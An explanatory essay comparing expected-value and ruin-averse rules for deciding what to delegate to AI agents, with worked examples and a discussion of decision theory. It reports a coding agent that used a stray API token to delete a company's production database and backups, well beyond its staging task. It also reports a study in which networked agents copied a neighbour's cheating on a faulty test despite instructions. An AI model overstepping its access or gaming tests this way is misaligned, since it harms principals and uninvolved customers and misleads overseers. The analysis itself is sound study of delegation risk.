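# Ruin-averse and expected-value rules for deciding what to delegate to AI

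## What is decided when a task is handed to an AI?

Delegating a task to an AI system means letting it choose and carry out actions, with whatever access that requires. The principal is the person or organisation that delegates the task and sets the terms. Most delegated tasks bring the principal a small gain in time or money, but a few go wrong, sometimes irreversibly. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have proposed several rules for deciding whether to accept this trade-off. Expected-value rules weigh gains and losses by their probabilities. Ruin-averse rules give special weight to losses that would end the principal's activity.

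### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database, which holds the live data customers depend on, of PocketOS, a small company that provides car rental firms with software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and the cloud provider Railway hosted the data. The AI Incident Database's *Jer Crane* page gives this date and these roles. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the sequence of events the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on X.

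The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system used for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. The deletion required an API token, a string of characters that authorises one program to give commands to another, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, and Crane did not know that it also authorised deletions. The agent deleted the production data, along with the backups that Railway kept in the same volume, using a single command that took nine seconds and required no confirmation.

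The newest backup Crane could access was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway then recovered the data. In *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, a report for ABC News, Leib (2026) writes that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both confirmed the recovery and said it took about 30 minutes after Cooper stepped in. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back "with all their data" and mentions offsite copies that Railway keeps against hardware failure and natural disaster. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) is slightly more guarded,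 describing the data as restored "apparently in full". PocketOS and its customers still lost working time.

Crane wrote that every Railway token carries full authority, while Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. The agent's reasons are even less certain. Futurism cautions that Crane's account relies on the agent's own explanation, which is not wholly reliable. Railway confirms both the deletion and the recovery, so neither depends on that explanation.

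### The options and who bears the loss

A principal with a task to do has roughly three options: have people do it, delegate it with a person approving the agent's actions or watching and stepping in, or delegate it fully. Keeping the task gives up the gain from delegation but still carries some risk, because people also make mistakes such as deleting databases. The relevant probability for the decision is therefore the amount that delegation adds. Full delegation brings the whole gain and the whole risk, while review reduces the risk by catching some failures but takes a reviewer's time.

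Customers of at least one AI developer usually choose some form of review. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on a sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running code or sending a message. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as emailing a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions. The percentages are rough because Claude itself classified the calls, which date from late 2025 and early 2026.

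The same study found that people review an agent's work differently as they gain experience. Newer users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run without approving its actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had reached their 750th session did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring and intervening. Such monitoring suits mistakes that unfold slowly, but would have done little to prevent a deletion that took nine seconds.

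The decision also depends on who bears the loss. PocketOS stood to gain from faster programming, but much of the loss that Saturday fell on rental firms that had no part in choosing the agent or what it could access. A principal that counts only its own losses will accept some risks that it would refuse if it had to bear everyone's.

### Criticality, verifiability and reversibility

The sensible option depends on the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists eleven task characteristics that affect how to delegate, including complexity, duration, cost and subjectivity. Criticality, verifiability and reversibility are the most useful of the eleven when the concern is rare and severe failures.

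Criticality is how important the task is and how severe the consequences are if the agent fails or performs badly. Verifiability is how difficult and expensive it is to check the result. A mathematical proof or formally specified code is easy to check, so the principal need not trust whoever produced it, while open-ended research needs either a trusted agent or laborious oversight. Reversibility is how far the task's effects can be undone. Drafting an email is reversible, but the paper's examples of irreversible tasks include sending one, executing a financial trade and deleting a database.

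Tomašev and colleagues tie the amount of oversight to these properties. An agent can hold standing permissions for routine work of low criticality and high reversibility. In high-stakes domains such as healthcare, it should receive access only for the duration of the immediate task and, where appropriate, only after a human approves. If a reversible sub-task fails, the system can reassign it, but if an irreversible and highly critical task fails, the system should stop immediately or call in a human.

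The PocketOS case shows why such a list can be hard to apply. The assigned task was a routine job in a test environment, neither critical nor hard to reverse. But a stray token gave the agent access to the production database, where it could take an action that was both critical and hard to reverse. A principal therefore has to rate not only the assigned work but also everything the agent could do with the access it has or can find.

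Reversibility also depended on how the deletion was made. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to cancel, but the same deletion through the API took effect immediately. (Railway has since extended the delay to the API, one of several ways to make failures recoverable.) High verifiability would not have helped either. Anyone can confirm that a database is missing, but checking afterward protects the principal only if the data can still be restored.

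### Recoverable, irreversible and ruinous failures

A failure is recoverable if the principal can restore the earlier state with a tolerable amount of time, effort and money. The PocketOS deletion turned out to be recoverable, although for more than a day Crane had good reason to think it wasn't.

An irreversible loss is one that nobody can undo, whether or not the principal survives it. Without the offsite copies, PocketOS would have permanently lost three months of reservations and new customer accounts. It would probably have survived, since Crane already had customers operating again from the old backup, though with large gaps in their data. Another possible example appears in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, where an agent with access to a production server reportedly erased months of editing. That loss is irreversible,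 but a producer with the money to edit the season again would survive it.

Ruin is a loss after which the principal cannot continue the activity, such as bankruptcy or death. Whether a loss is ruinous depends on the principal's buffer, which is the wealth or slack it has left before reaching that point. The same deletion might ruin a producer that had spent its whole budget on the first edit.

### A running example

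An invented case makes the rules easier to compare. An agent saves its principal $200 on every job, but each job also carries a 1 in 10,000 chance that the agent causes an irrecoverable loss of $1 million, regardless of what happened on earlier jobs. The principal has no insurance and receives the $200 even on a job that causes the loss.

A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely an outcome is; here the probability of failure is 0.0001. The expected value of an option is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For one fully delegated job, measured against keeping the task, that gives

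$200 − (0.0001 × $1,000,000) = $200 − $100 = $100.

By the same arithmetic, even a perfect review removes only $100 of expected loss per job, so a review that costs more than that lowers the expected value.

Three principals consider the offer. The first is a firm worth $500,000. A single failure costs twice that and bankrupts it, and its creditors or the people harmed bear the unpaid half of the loss. The second is a firm worth $2 million, which would survive one failure with about half its wealth but have little or nothing left after another. The third is a very large company, for which $1 million is an ordinary operating loss. The $200, the $1 million and the expected value of $100 a job are the same for all three, as long as each counts the whole loss, including any part that others bear. Expected value alone does not account for the differences in their wealth, which is the main limit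 that critics of the rule point to.

### Known and unknown probabilities

The example states the chance of failure, but in practice a principal seldom has such a figure. The probability that a fair die lands on six follows from the die's shape, and motor insurers can estimate the frequency of crashes from very large numbers of past ones. Economists often call cases like these "risk" and keep "uncertainty" or "ambiguity" for cases where nobody can put a well-founded number on the chance. Uncertainty is one of the eleven characteristics that Tomašev and colleagues list, and it covers ambiguity about the environment, the inputs or the probability of success.

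The chance of a rare failure is hard to estimate from a good record. Suppose an agent has completed 1,000 jobs without a disaster. The probability of such a record is about 90% if the true chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 per job, and still about 37% if it is 1 in 1,000. The record favours the lower chance but is far from ruling out the higher one, which would turn the expected value of a job from a gain of $100 into a loss of $800. Records also go out of date, since a new model, a new tool or a forgotten token can change the chance of disaster without anyone noticing.

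PocketOS was in this position. Crane had chosen the model he considered the best on sale and had written explicit safety rules into the project's configuration. "I thought we were protected," he told ABC News in an interview reported by Leib. Cooper's first reply to the news of the deletion, as Crane quotes it, was that it "1000% shouldn't be possible". Both men had treated the deletion as impossible, rather than making an estimate of its probability that proved too low.

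### The rules

The main rules for deciding whether to accept such a trade differ in what the principal must know to use them. Maximin and minimax regret require only a list of the options and their possible outcomes, while the others also require probabilities, or at least a bound on them.

- Expected value: choose the option with the highest probability-weighted sum of outcomes, usually counted in money.
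- Expected utility: take the same sum over how good each outcome is for the principal, which need not be proportional to money.
- The Kelly rule, after the Bell Labs researcher John L. Kelly Jr.: choose the exposure that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, and so its long-run growth rate.
- Ergodicity arguments: judge an option by its time-average growth rate, the rate that one principal experiences over a long run, as opposed to the average over many principals.
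- Safety-first rules: minimise the probability of disaster, or cap it, before comparing gains.
- Maximin: choose the option whose worst outcome is best.
- Minimax regret: choose the option whose largest shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest.

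## When is expected value a good enough rule?

A principal that follows the expected-value rule delegates a job when the gain is larger than the added probability of failure multiplied by the loss. With g for the gain, p for the probability and L for the loss, the condition is

g > p × L.

In the running example, each job has an expected value of $100, so all three principals should delegate, whatever their wealth. The break-even probability of failure is g/L, here 1 in 5,000. If the agent failed just twice as often as its principal believed, the expected value would fall to zero.

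### Averaging over many jobs

By the law of large numbers, the average result of many independent repetitions of a gamble almost certainly comes close to its expected value. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) describes the common argument, based on this theorem, that someone who always takes the option with the higher expected value will, over enough decisions, do better than they would under many other policies.

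When failures are rare, the number of jobs needed can be very large. In the running example, the result of a single job has a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) of about $10,000, which is a hundred times the expected gain. Over n independent jobs, the standard deviation of the average result per job falls to $10,000 / √n.

| Jobs | Expected failures | Average gain per job, with standard deviation | Chance of an overall loss |
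|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | $100 ± $316 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1 | $100 ± $100 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 10 | $100 ± $32 | 0.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | $100 ± $10 | practically zero |

A very large company that delegates a million jobs can treat the $100 as nearly certain. A firm that delegates only 1,000 will probably never see a failure, but it has about a 10% chance of a net loss of at least $800,000.

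According to Wilkinson, the philosopher Bradley Monton objects that people live only once and make too few decisions for their luck to even out. Wilkinson answers that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, so their results can average out even if no single person's do. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that all but the most risk-averse people would want to maximise expected value in every decision if they considered the whole series of decisions together. Both arguments concern moral value, which adds up across people, whereas a firm that loses $1 million cannot pay its creditors with other firms' gains.

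### Failures that come together

The table also assumes that jobs fail independently. Failures can instead be correlated, meaning they tend to happen together, for example because many agents run on the same model. Correlation changes the spread of results around the expected value but not the expected value itself, since the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

Suppose 10,000 jobs have an expected total gain of $1 million. If failures are independent, the likely results range from a gain of $2 million, with no failures, to a loss of $1 million or $2 million. But if a single hidden flaw makes either every job fail or none, the principal has a 99.99% chance of gaining $2 million and a 0.01% chance of losing about $10 billion. The expected gain is still $1 million, but pooling the jobs does not protect the principal at all.

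Weaker correlation does much the same damage. If ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two jobs, the standard deviation of the average result per job is

$10,000 × √(1/n + ρ(1 − 1/n)).

For a million jobs, this is $10 when ρ is zero and about $1,000 when ρ is 0.01, and delegating more jobs barely reduces the second figure. With failures this rare, even a correlation of 0.01 means that once one job has failed, the chance that any other given job also fails rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100.

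AI agents that can see each other's work can also fail together by imitating one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running the same OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass, and was told not to write code to get round the test. One planted agent cheated in every round, and every agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The shared model and task do not explain this on their own, because only 2 of 159 agents cheated in teams of 256 whose members had no earlier work to look at.

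The effect did not appear on a second problem, where none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. It was weaker where honest agents posted warnings, with 12% of agents cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% where honest agents stayed silent. In a separate experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them. Cheating on a test is a much milder and more common failure than destroying a database, so these percentages cannot simply replace ρ in the formula. They are still good evidence against assuming that agents fail independently when they share their work. A principal that runs many copies of one agent should compare its wealth with the loss from a whole batch of failures rather than from a single failure.

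### From expected money to expected utility

Another defence of averaging does not need repetition at all. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern started from four conditions, or axioms, on a person's preferences between gambles:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
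- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: a person who prefers A to B still does so after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third gamble.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function, even in a one-off decision.

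Continuity is the expected-utility axiom that matters most for ruin. A principal that accepts it must agree that some nonzero chance of bankruptcy is small enough to accept for a $200 gain over the status quo. Refusing to trade any chance of ruin for any gain therefore means rejecting the axiom, and with it expected utility.

The usual argument for obeying the axioms is that people who break them can lose money for nothing. *Why you must maximize expected utility*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of someone who pays a penny to swap option A for option B, then another penny to swap back. Its author was impressed by the argument but not fully convinced, because a person might break an axiom only when nobody could exploit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of instrumental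 rationality, but lists four challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that cannot be compared, imprecise probabilities, and risk aversion.

The axioms don't support maximising expected money, because they leave the shape of the utility function almost entirely open. They allow utility to rise more slowly as wealth grows. The function is then concave and the person is risk-averse, meaning that they prefer a sure sum to a gamble with the same expected payoff.

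Suppose, for instance, that a firm's utility is the square root of its wealth in dollars. For the firm worth $2 million, the $200 saving adds about 0.0707 to utility, while a failure subtracts about 414. The expected change from delegating one job is

(0.9999 × 0.0707) − (0.0001 × 414) ≈ 0.0293,

which equals the utility of a sure gain of about $83. So the firm should still delegate, but the job is worth $83 to it, not $100. For a company worth $1 billion, the same function gives a value within three cents of $100, and for a firm worth exactly $1 million it gives only about $3. A more sharply curved function can reverse the decision. If utility is minus one divided by wealth, any firm worth less than about $2 million should refuse the job.

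A principal can therefore use expected money as a shortcut when the largest loss, including any batch of correlated failures, is small compared with its wealth. Even a curved utility function is almost straight over so small a range of wealth. The shortcut fails for the firm worth $500,000, which a single failure would bankrupt. A utility function of present wealth alone also omits the value of the later jobs that firm would lose by going bankrupt.

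### Accuracy, alignment and reach

The running example takes the agent's chance of failure as given. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) instead derives the decision to delegate from three properties of the agent, all of which the principal may be uncertain about. Accuracy is how well the agent's beliefs match the facts, value alignment is how closely its aims match the principal's, and reach is the range of problems and actions available to it.

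They begin with an agent that shares the principal's values and faces the same problems, so that only beliefs differ. In one of their examples, the world is in state a or state b, and the principal considers each equally likely. One bet pays 1 in state a and loses 1 in state b, and another does the reverse, so each is worth 0 to the principal. The agent has better information. It assigns probability 0.8 to a when the state is a, and probability 0.9 to b when the state is b. It therefore chooses the first bet in state a, valuing it at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the second in state b, valuing it at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The agent wins 1 in both states, so delegating is worth 1 to the principal, compared with 0 for choosing alone.

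The harder question is when a principal should delegate every possible decision to an agent, which Herrmann and colleagues call universal delegation. If values are shared, the answer is a theorem that Kevin Dorst and co-authors, Levinstein among them, proved in 2021 (Theorem 3.2 in the paper). The principal should prefer to delegate every decision if and only if it totally trusts the agent. Total trust means that on learning that the agent expects any quantity to be at least t, the principal also expects it to be at least t. In symbols, with E for the agent's expectation and E_π for the principal's,

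E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every threshold t.

This must hold for both the running time of a program and the chance of deleting a database, so an agent that is excellent at most things but overconfident about one of them fails the test.

Theorem 3.4 lets the principal's and agent's values differ. It assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values and that the set of possible actions is rich enough. Universal delegation is then rational only if the agent would share the principal's ranking of every pair of actions once the principal knew exactly what the agent believed and wanted. If the principal would prefer one action and the agent another, there is a problem that offers those two actions and makes them differ only in the circumstances where the disagreement arises. The principal should not delegate that problem, but universal delegation would include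 it.

Delegating one kind of task requires much less. Suppose a principal thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and must accept or refuse a bet on rain at a price it does not yet know. Its agent always says 60% when rain is coming and 40% when it is not. The principal should delegate whatever the price turns out to be. If a bet that pays $1 if it rains is priced at 55 cents, the principal would refuse it on its own, while the agent would buy it exactly when it is going to rain. The two still disagree about some bets. If the principal heard "60%", it would be sure of rain and would pay 90 cents, but the agent would refuse at that price. This disagreement does no harm, because without the agent, the principal would have refused at that price too.

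Delegation can be worthwhile even when the delegate is no more accurate, if the delegate has access to better options. In another example, Alice can open any of three boxes, and Bob can open those three and two better ones. They have the same beliefs, and both open a box only if its expected payoff is not negative. If each available box is equally likely to come up, Alice averages 0.67 per box and Bob averages 1.9. Alice should therefore hire Bob even if his own interests, which she doesn't share, lead him to keep up to 1.23 per box for himself.

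Herrmann and colleagues add that reach can make outcomes much worse, as the stray token did at PocketOS. In their comparison, such failures count against delegation even if the agent does the assigned work as well as the principal.

The framework cannot show whether expected utility is the right rule, because it assumes that both the principal and the agent maximise it. Herrmann and colleagues accept that this rarely holds in practice, particularly for AI systems built from neural networks, whose preferences may be inconsistent or change with context. They defend the assumption as a benchmark, arguing that if universal delegation requires near-perfect alignment even when the agent is ideally rational, an opaque agent should be even harder to trust. This defence supports the negative result better than the positive one, because an agent whose behaviour changes with context may perform well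 on a kind of task for months and then fail on the next instance.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Expected value can also make a decision depend on a tiny probability that nobody can measure, because it multiplies each loss by its probability. Suppose each job in the running example also has a 1 in a billion chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. That adds $1,000 to the expected cost and turns an expected gain of $100 into an expected loss of $900. If the chance is 1 in 100 billion, the added cost is only $10 and the principal should still delegate.

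Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that the difficulty is not specific to expected value. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each looks excellent. After 50,000 trades, the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

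Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for ranking gambles is reckless, timid or non-transitive, and each option is awkward. A reckless theory ranks an arbitrarily tiny chance of a sufficiently large good above any sure good. A timid theory sometimes permits refusing an enormous increase in the prize to avoid a minute reduction in its probability. A non-transitive theory allows each gamble in a series to be better than the one before it without the last being better than the first. Expected value is reckless whenever value has no upper limit.

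The same choice arises for losses, which matter more for delegation. A reckless principal would accept a certain disaster to avoid an arbitrarily tiny chance of a sufficiently greater one. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) asks whether to make significant sacrifices to reduce very slightly the chance of an extremely bad outcome. Applied without limit, such reasoning could forbid nearly all delegation, and perhaps nearly all alternatives to it.

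Wilkinson accepts the reckless position, calling it fanaticism, and argues that the intuition against it is weak evidence because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment Wilkinson cites, participants would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss, and people who dismiss a chance that large are poor judges of whether smaller ones deserve attention.

A common way to avoid recklessness is to bound utility, so that no outcome counts for more than a fixed amount. This is plausible for a firm's own money, since its owners can lose only what they have put in. It is less plausible for harm to others because, as Beckstead and Thomas point out, additional years of suffering do not seem to become less bad as they accumulate. Bounded utility also encourages gambling when outcomes are near the lower bound. Suppose no outcome can be worse than −100 and a guaranteed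 disaster has a utility of −99. A 98% chance of a disaster a thousand times as large, with no harm otherwise, is then preferable, because its expected utility is no lower than −98.

Another reply is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the philosopher Petra Kosonen's work, mentions two historical proposals, 1 in 10,000 from Buffon and 1 in 144,768 from Condorcet. Buffon's figure equals the chance of failure in the running example. If the chance were slightly lower, a principal using his threshold would ignore the possible loss, however large, and count the full $200 as profit. Considering jobs one at a time, it would do the same on every job, although the chance of at least one failure over 10,000 jobs is about 63%, a risk it would count if it considered the jobs together.

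Thresholds have other problems. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, observes that someone who ignores small risks becomes indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a small risk of a bad outcome and an equally small risk of a far worse one. Beckstead and Thomas add that any outcome can be divided into many slightly different versions, each with a probability below the threshold. They repair the rule by ignoring the very best and very worst outcomes, up to a fixed total probability, except to break ties. But near the cut-off, even the smallest change in probability then outweighs any change in the size of the payoff. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* argues that any procedure for choosing which small probabilities to ignore leads either to fanatical verdicts or to circular preferences.

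Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that both replies also fail to address most real decisions. Usually the disaster could happen whatever the principal chooses, so the choice slightly shifts its probability rather than raising it from zero. If a data centre already has a 10% chance of a catastrophic breach and delegation raises that to 10.0001%, the breach is far too probable to ignore, and a bound on utility need not make the increase unimportant. Tarsney suggests that in some such cases rationality may require neither the fanatical choice nor its opposite.

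Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, offer a reply that keeps classical decision theory unchanged. They discuss a stranger who promises a vast reward in return for a small payment. They compare their "many muggers" answer to the objection that Pascal's wager ignores the many other gods that might exist. By analogy, keeping a task in human hands may also carry a remote chance of catastrophe, so a principal deciding whether to delegate should not count only the risk that somebody has just mentioned. This argument helps only if the principal has no evidence that one chance is larger than the other.

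A firm ceiling on the loss protects the principal more than any of these replies. If nothing the agent can do will cost more than $1 million, a one-in-a-billion scenario adds at most a tenth of a cent to a job's expected cost, so the principal can leave it out without deciding whether fanaticism is true.

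## What changes when one failure ends everything?

A single $1 million failure would bankrupt a firm worth $500,000, so capping the loss at $1 million does not protect it. Bankruptcy is an absorbing state, which a process can enter but never leave. A calculation for one job leaves out the later jobs the firm would lose and how the chance of bankruptcy accumulates as the firm keeps delegating.

### The chance of at least one failure

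An agent gets through one job without failing with probability 1 − p. If jobs fail independently and p stays the same, it gets through n jobs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is the remainder:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose the firm delegates 250 jobs a year, about one for each working day, and p is 1 in 10,000.

| Period | Jobs | Chance of at least one failure | Total saving so far |
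|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 250 | 2.5% | $50,000 |
| 10 years | 2,500 | 22% | $500,000 |
| 28 years | 7,000 | 50% | $1.4 million |
| 100 years | 25,000 | 92% | $5 million |

For short periods, multiplying n by p gives nearly the same answer. Over ten years it gives 25%, which is slightly too high because it counts second and third failures, which can't happen once the first has bankrupted the firm.

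A manager who reviews the arrangement every January will always find a 2.5% risk for the coming year, because the years already survived no longer count. The manager will see the 22% risk only by considering the decade as a whole, which is why some safety-first rules cap the cumulative chance of ruin rather than the chance per job.

### Average scores and repeated success

Published test scores for AI models usually give the share of questions a model answers correctly on one try, but a principal that delegates repeatedly needs to know how often the model gets through a whole series without a mistake. *Humanity's First Exam* (Oran Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into families of four close variants, and a model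 passes a family only if it answers every variant correctly on all four tries (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but passed only 86% of families on average.

The 86% is still much better than independent errors would produce. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would give 16 correct answers in a row only 61% of the time. The models did better because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. Software tasks show a similar pattern. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of data from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, in which models attempted the same tasks several times. The attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if attempts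 had been independent.

For the same average failure rate, a small firm that one failure would bankrupt is safer when failures come together, whether on one type of job or in one short period. Suppose 99% of job types are safe and the other 1% fail once in every 100 attempts, so that the average chance of failure is still 1 in 10,000. A firm that does one type of job 2,500 times, without knowing whether that type is safe, faces about a 1% chance of ruin. A firm that draws a new type at random for every job faces a 22% chance. Correlated failures are bad for a very large company, which has to pay for all of them, but a small firm is bankrupt after the first, so later ones add no further loss.

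The 14% of families that the best models failed can't be used as an estimate of p, because a wrong answer on the exam, such as a miscount of mugs, is not a catastrophe and harms nobody. The exam gave the models no actions to take, and visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. With 3,264 answers from each model, the exam is also too small to reveal a risk as rare as 1 in 10,000. People are an imperfect standard too, since Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on one attempt.

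Failures can also accumulate within a single long job. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested nine models and found that success fell geometrically as tasks grew longer, so an agent that seems reliable at 8 steps can be close to always failing by 32. For instance, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 8 steps 66% of the time and 32 steps only 19%.

An agent that has worked for an hour without trouble may be no safer for a principal to rely on in the next hour. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) suggested that agents have a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each further minute of work, measured by how long a person would take. If so, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al.,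 2025) found that in METR's data they were only a quarter to a sixth as long.

Ord concluded in 2026 that the hazard falls as a task goes on. But Ruiqi Zhao proves that success rates across tasks of different lengths cannot establish this. If some tasks are hard and others easy, the hard ones tend to fail early and the easy ones remain, so the average hazard can fall even if it is constant or rising within every task. Repeated attempts at the same task can help distinguish the two explanations. In METR's older data, these attempts are evidence against a falling hazard for five leading models, but only under assumptions that cannot be verified from the data. The newer data are inconclusive. A principal should not assume that a long job becomes safer as it proceeds.

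### Does repetition make ruin certain?

If each try carries an independent probability p of ruin, the probability of ruin within n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows for any p above zero. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) use this fact in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, taking a risk of one in ten thousand as their example. They argue that if it seems reasonable to accept a small risk of ruin once, it is equally reasonable to accept it again, and someone who keeps accepting it is eventually ruined. They conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

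They intend this for public policy and for harms that could spread across the world, such as human extinction. They think whether an individual risks everything is generally a matter of preference. The argument would also be weaker for a firm, because it depends on the firm continuing to take a risk that never shrinks towards zero. If the yearly risk starts at 2.5% and falls by a tenth each year as the agent and its safeguards improve, the chance that the failure ever happens is about 22%, even if the firm delegates for ever.

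A growing buffer has a similar effect. If the firm worth $500,000 keeps every $200 it saves, it will have $1 million after 2,500 jobs without a failure, just enough to pay for one. By a standard formula from insurance mathematics, its chance of ever going bankrupt is about 36%, compared with about 5% for the firm worth $2 million. Both figures assume that the firms have no other income or spending and delegate forever. If the smaller firm paid out its savings to its owners instead, its buffer would never grow and it would be certain to go bankrupt eventually. The Kelly rule can also address how much a principal can risk while keeping its wealth above a ruin threshold.

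Taleb and colleagues also make an argument that does not depend on repetition. They measure harm by how much is destroyed and for how long. Because ruin is permanent, they count its harm as infinite, so no finite gain can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. But this makes a 50% chance of ruin no worse than a one-in-a-billion chance, since both have infinite expected harm. It also makes keeping a task in human hands no better than delegating it to AI, because people can bankrupt a firm too.

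A loss can also be permanent without being infinite. If a firm values a dollar next year slightly less than a dollar today, an income that never ends has a finite value today, and so does its loss. An expected-value calculation can then include that loss like any other.

### Counting the lost future

Let b be the gain from each task that succeeds and p the probability that a task ruins the principal. The discount factor β is the value today of $1 that arrives one task later. It is below 1 because the principal could earn interest on money it has now and because the business might end for an unrelated reason.

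Let V be the value of delegating every task from now on. With probability p the principal is ruined and gets nothing, now or later. (In this simplified model it receives no gain on the task that ruins it, unlike in the running example.) With probability 1 − p it gains b and then faces the next task in exactly the same position, which is worth βV today. So

V = (1 − p)(b + βV),

and solving for V gives

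V = (1 − p)b / (1 − β(1 − p)).

Take b = 1, p = 0.001 and β = 0.999. Then

V = 0.999 / 0.001999 ≈ 500.

A human process that earns only 0.5 per task but never causes ruin has a value of 0.5 / (1 − 0.999) = 500, the same as the agent's. On a single task, the agent's expected gain is 0.999, about twice the human process's 0.5. But because ruin also ends all future earnings, the agent must be twice as productive to break even.

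The agent must be approximately 1 + p/(1 − β) times as productive as a safe process, so the required advantage depends on how the chance of ruin, p, compares with the discount per task, 1 − β. The table gives the required advantage.

| Chance of ruin per task | β = 0.99 | β = 0.999 | β = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 | 2 | 11 |
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 11 | 102 |

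The more a principal values its future, the more cautious it should be. At 250 tasks a year, a β of 0.999 means the principal values income a year away at 22% less than income today, which is a steep discount. A discount rate of 5% a year corresponds to a β of about 0.9998. At that β, an agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing ruin must be almost six times as productive as the safe process to be worth using.

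The human process may also be risky. If people have a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing ruin on each task, half the agent's chance, then with β at 0.999 the agent needs to be only about a third more productive than they are.

This is consistent with the earlier condition for delegating, g > p × L, as long as L includes the value of the lost future. In the worked case, moving one task from people to the agent gains 0.5 and adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a future worth 500, so the gain equals the expected loss.

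For the firm worth $500,000, let F be the present value of the profits it expects to earn after today if it keeps the task in human hands. Its $500,000 is what it already owns, so F comes on top. A failure costs $1 million, counting the creditors' share, and also destroys F. Delegating a job is worthwhile only if

$200 > 0.0001 × ($1,000,000 + F),

which means that F must be below $1 million. At a discount rate of 5%, a profit of $50,000 a year for ever has exactly that value. A firm with better prospects should refuse the job, even though the original calculation gave it an expected gain of $100. If it ignores its creditors and counts only its own $500,000, it will accept the job as long as F is below $1.5 million.

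Much of what looks like special aversion to ruin is expected-value reasoning that counts future gains and losses. A business owner who turns down a profitable gamble because it might close the business may still be maximizing expected value, without being risk-averse. Here, expected value is measured in money, with each extra dollar counted equally at every level of wealth. An owner who values extra money less as wealth grows would have further reason for caution.

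The same reasoning can justify recklessness. A firm that expects to close next year has little future to lose, so it has reason to accept risks that a healthy competitor would refuse. Counting the creditors' losses limits this effect but does not remove it.

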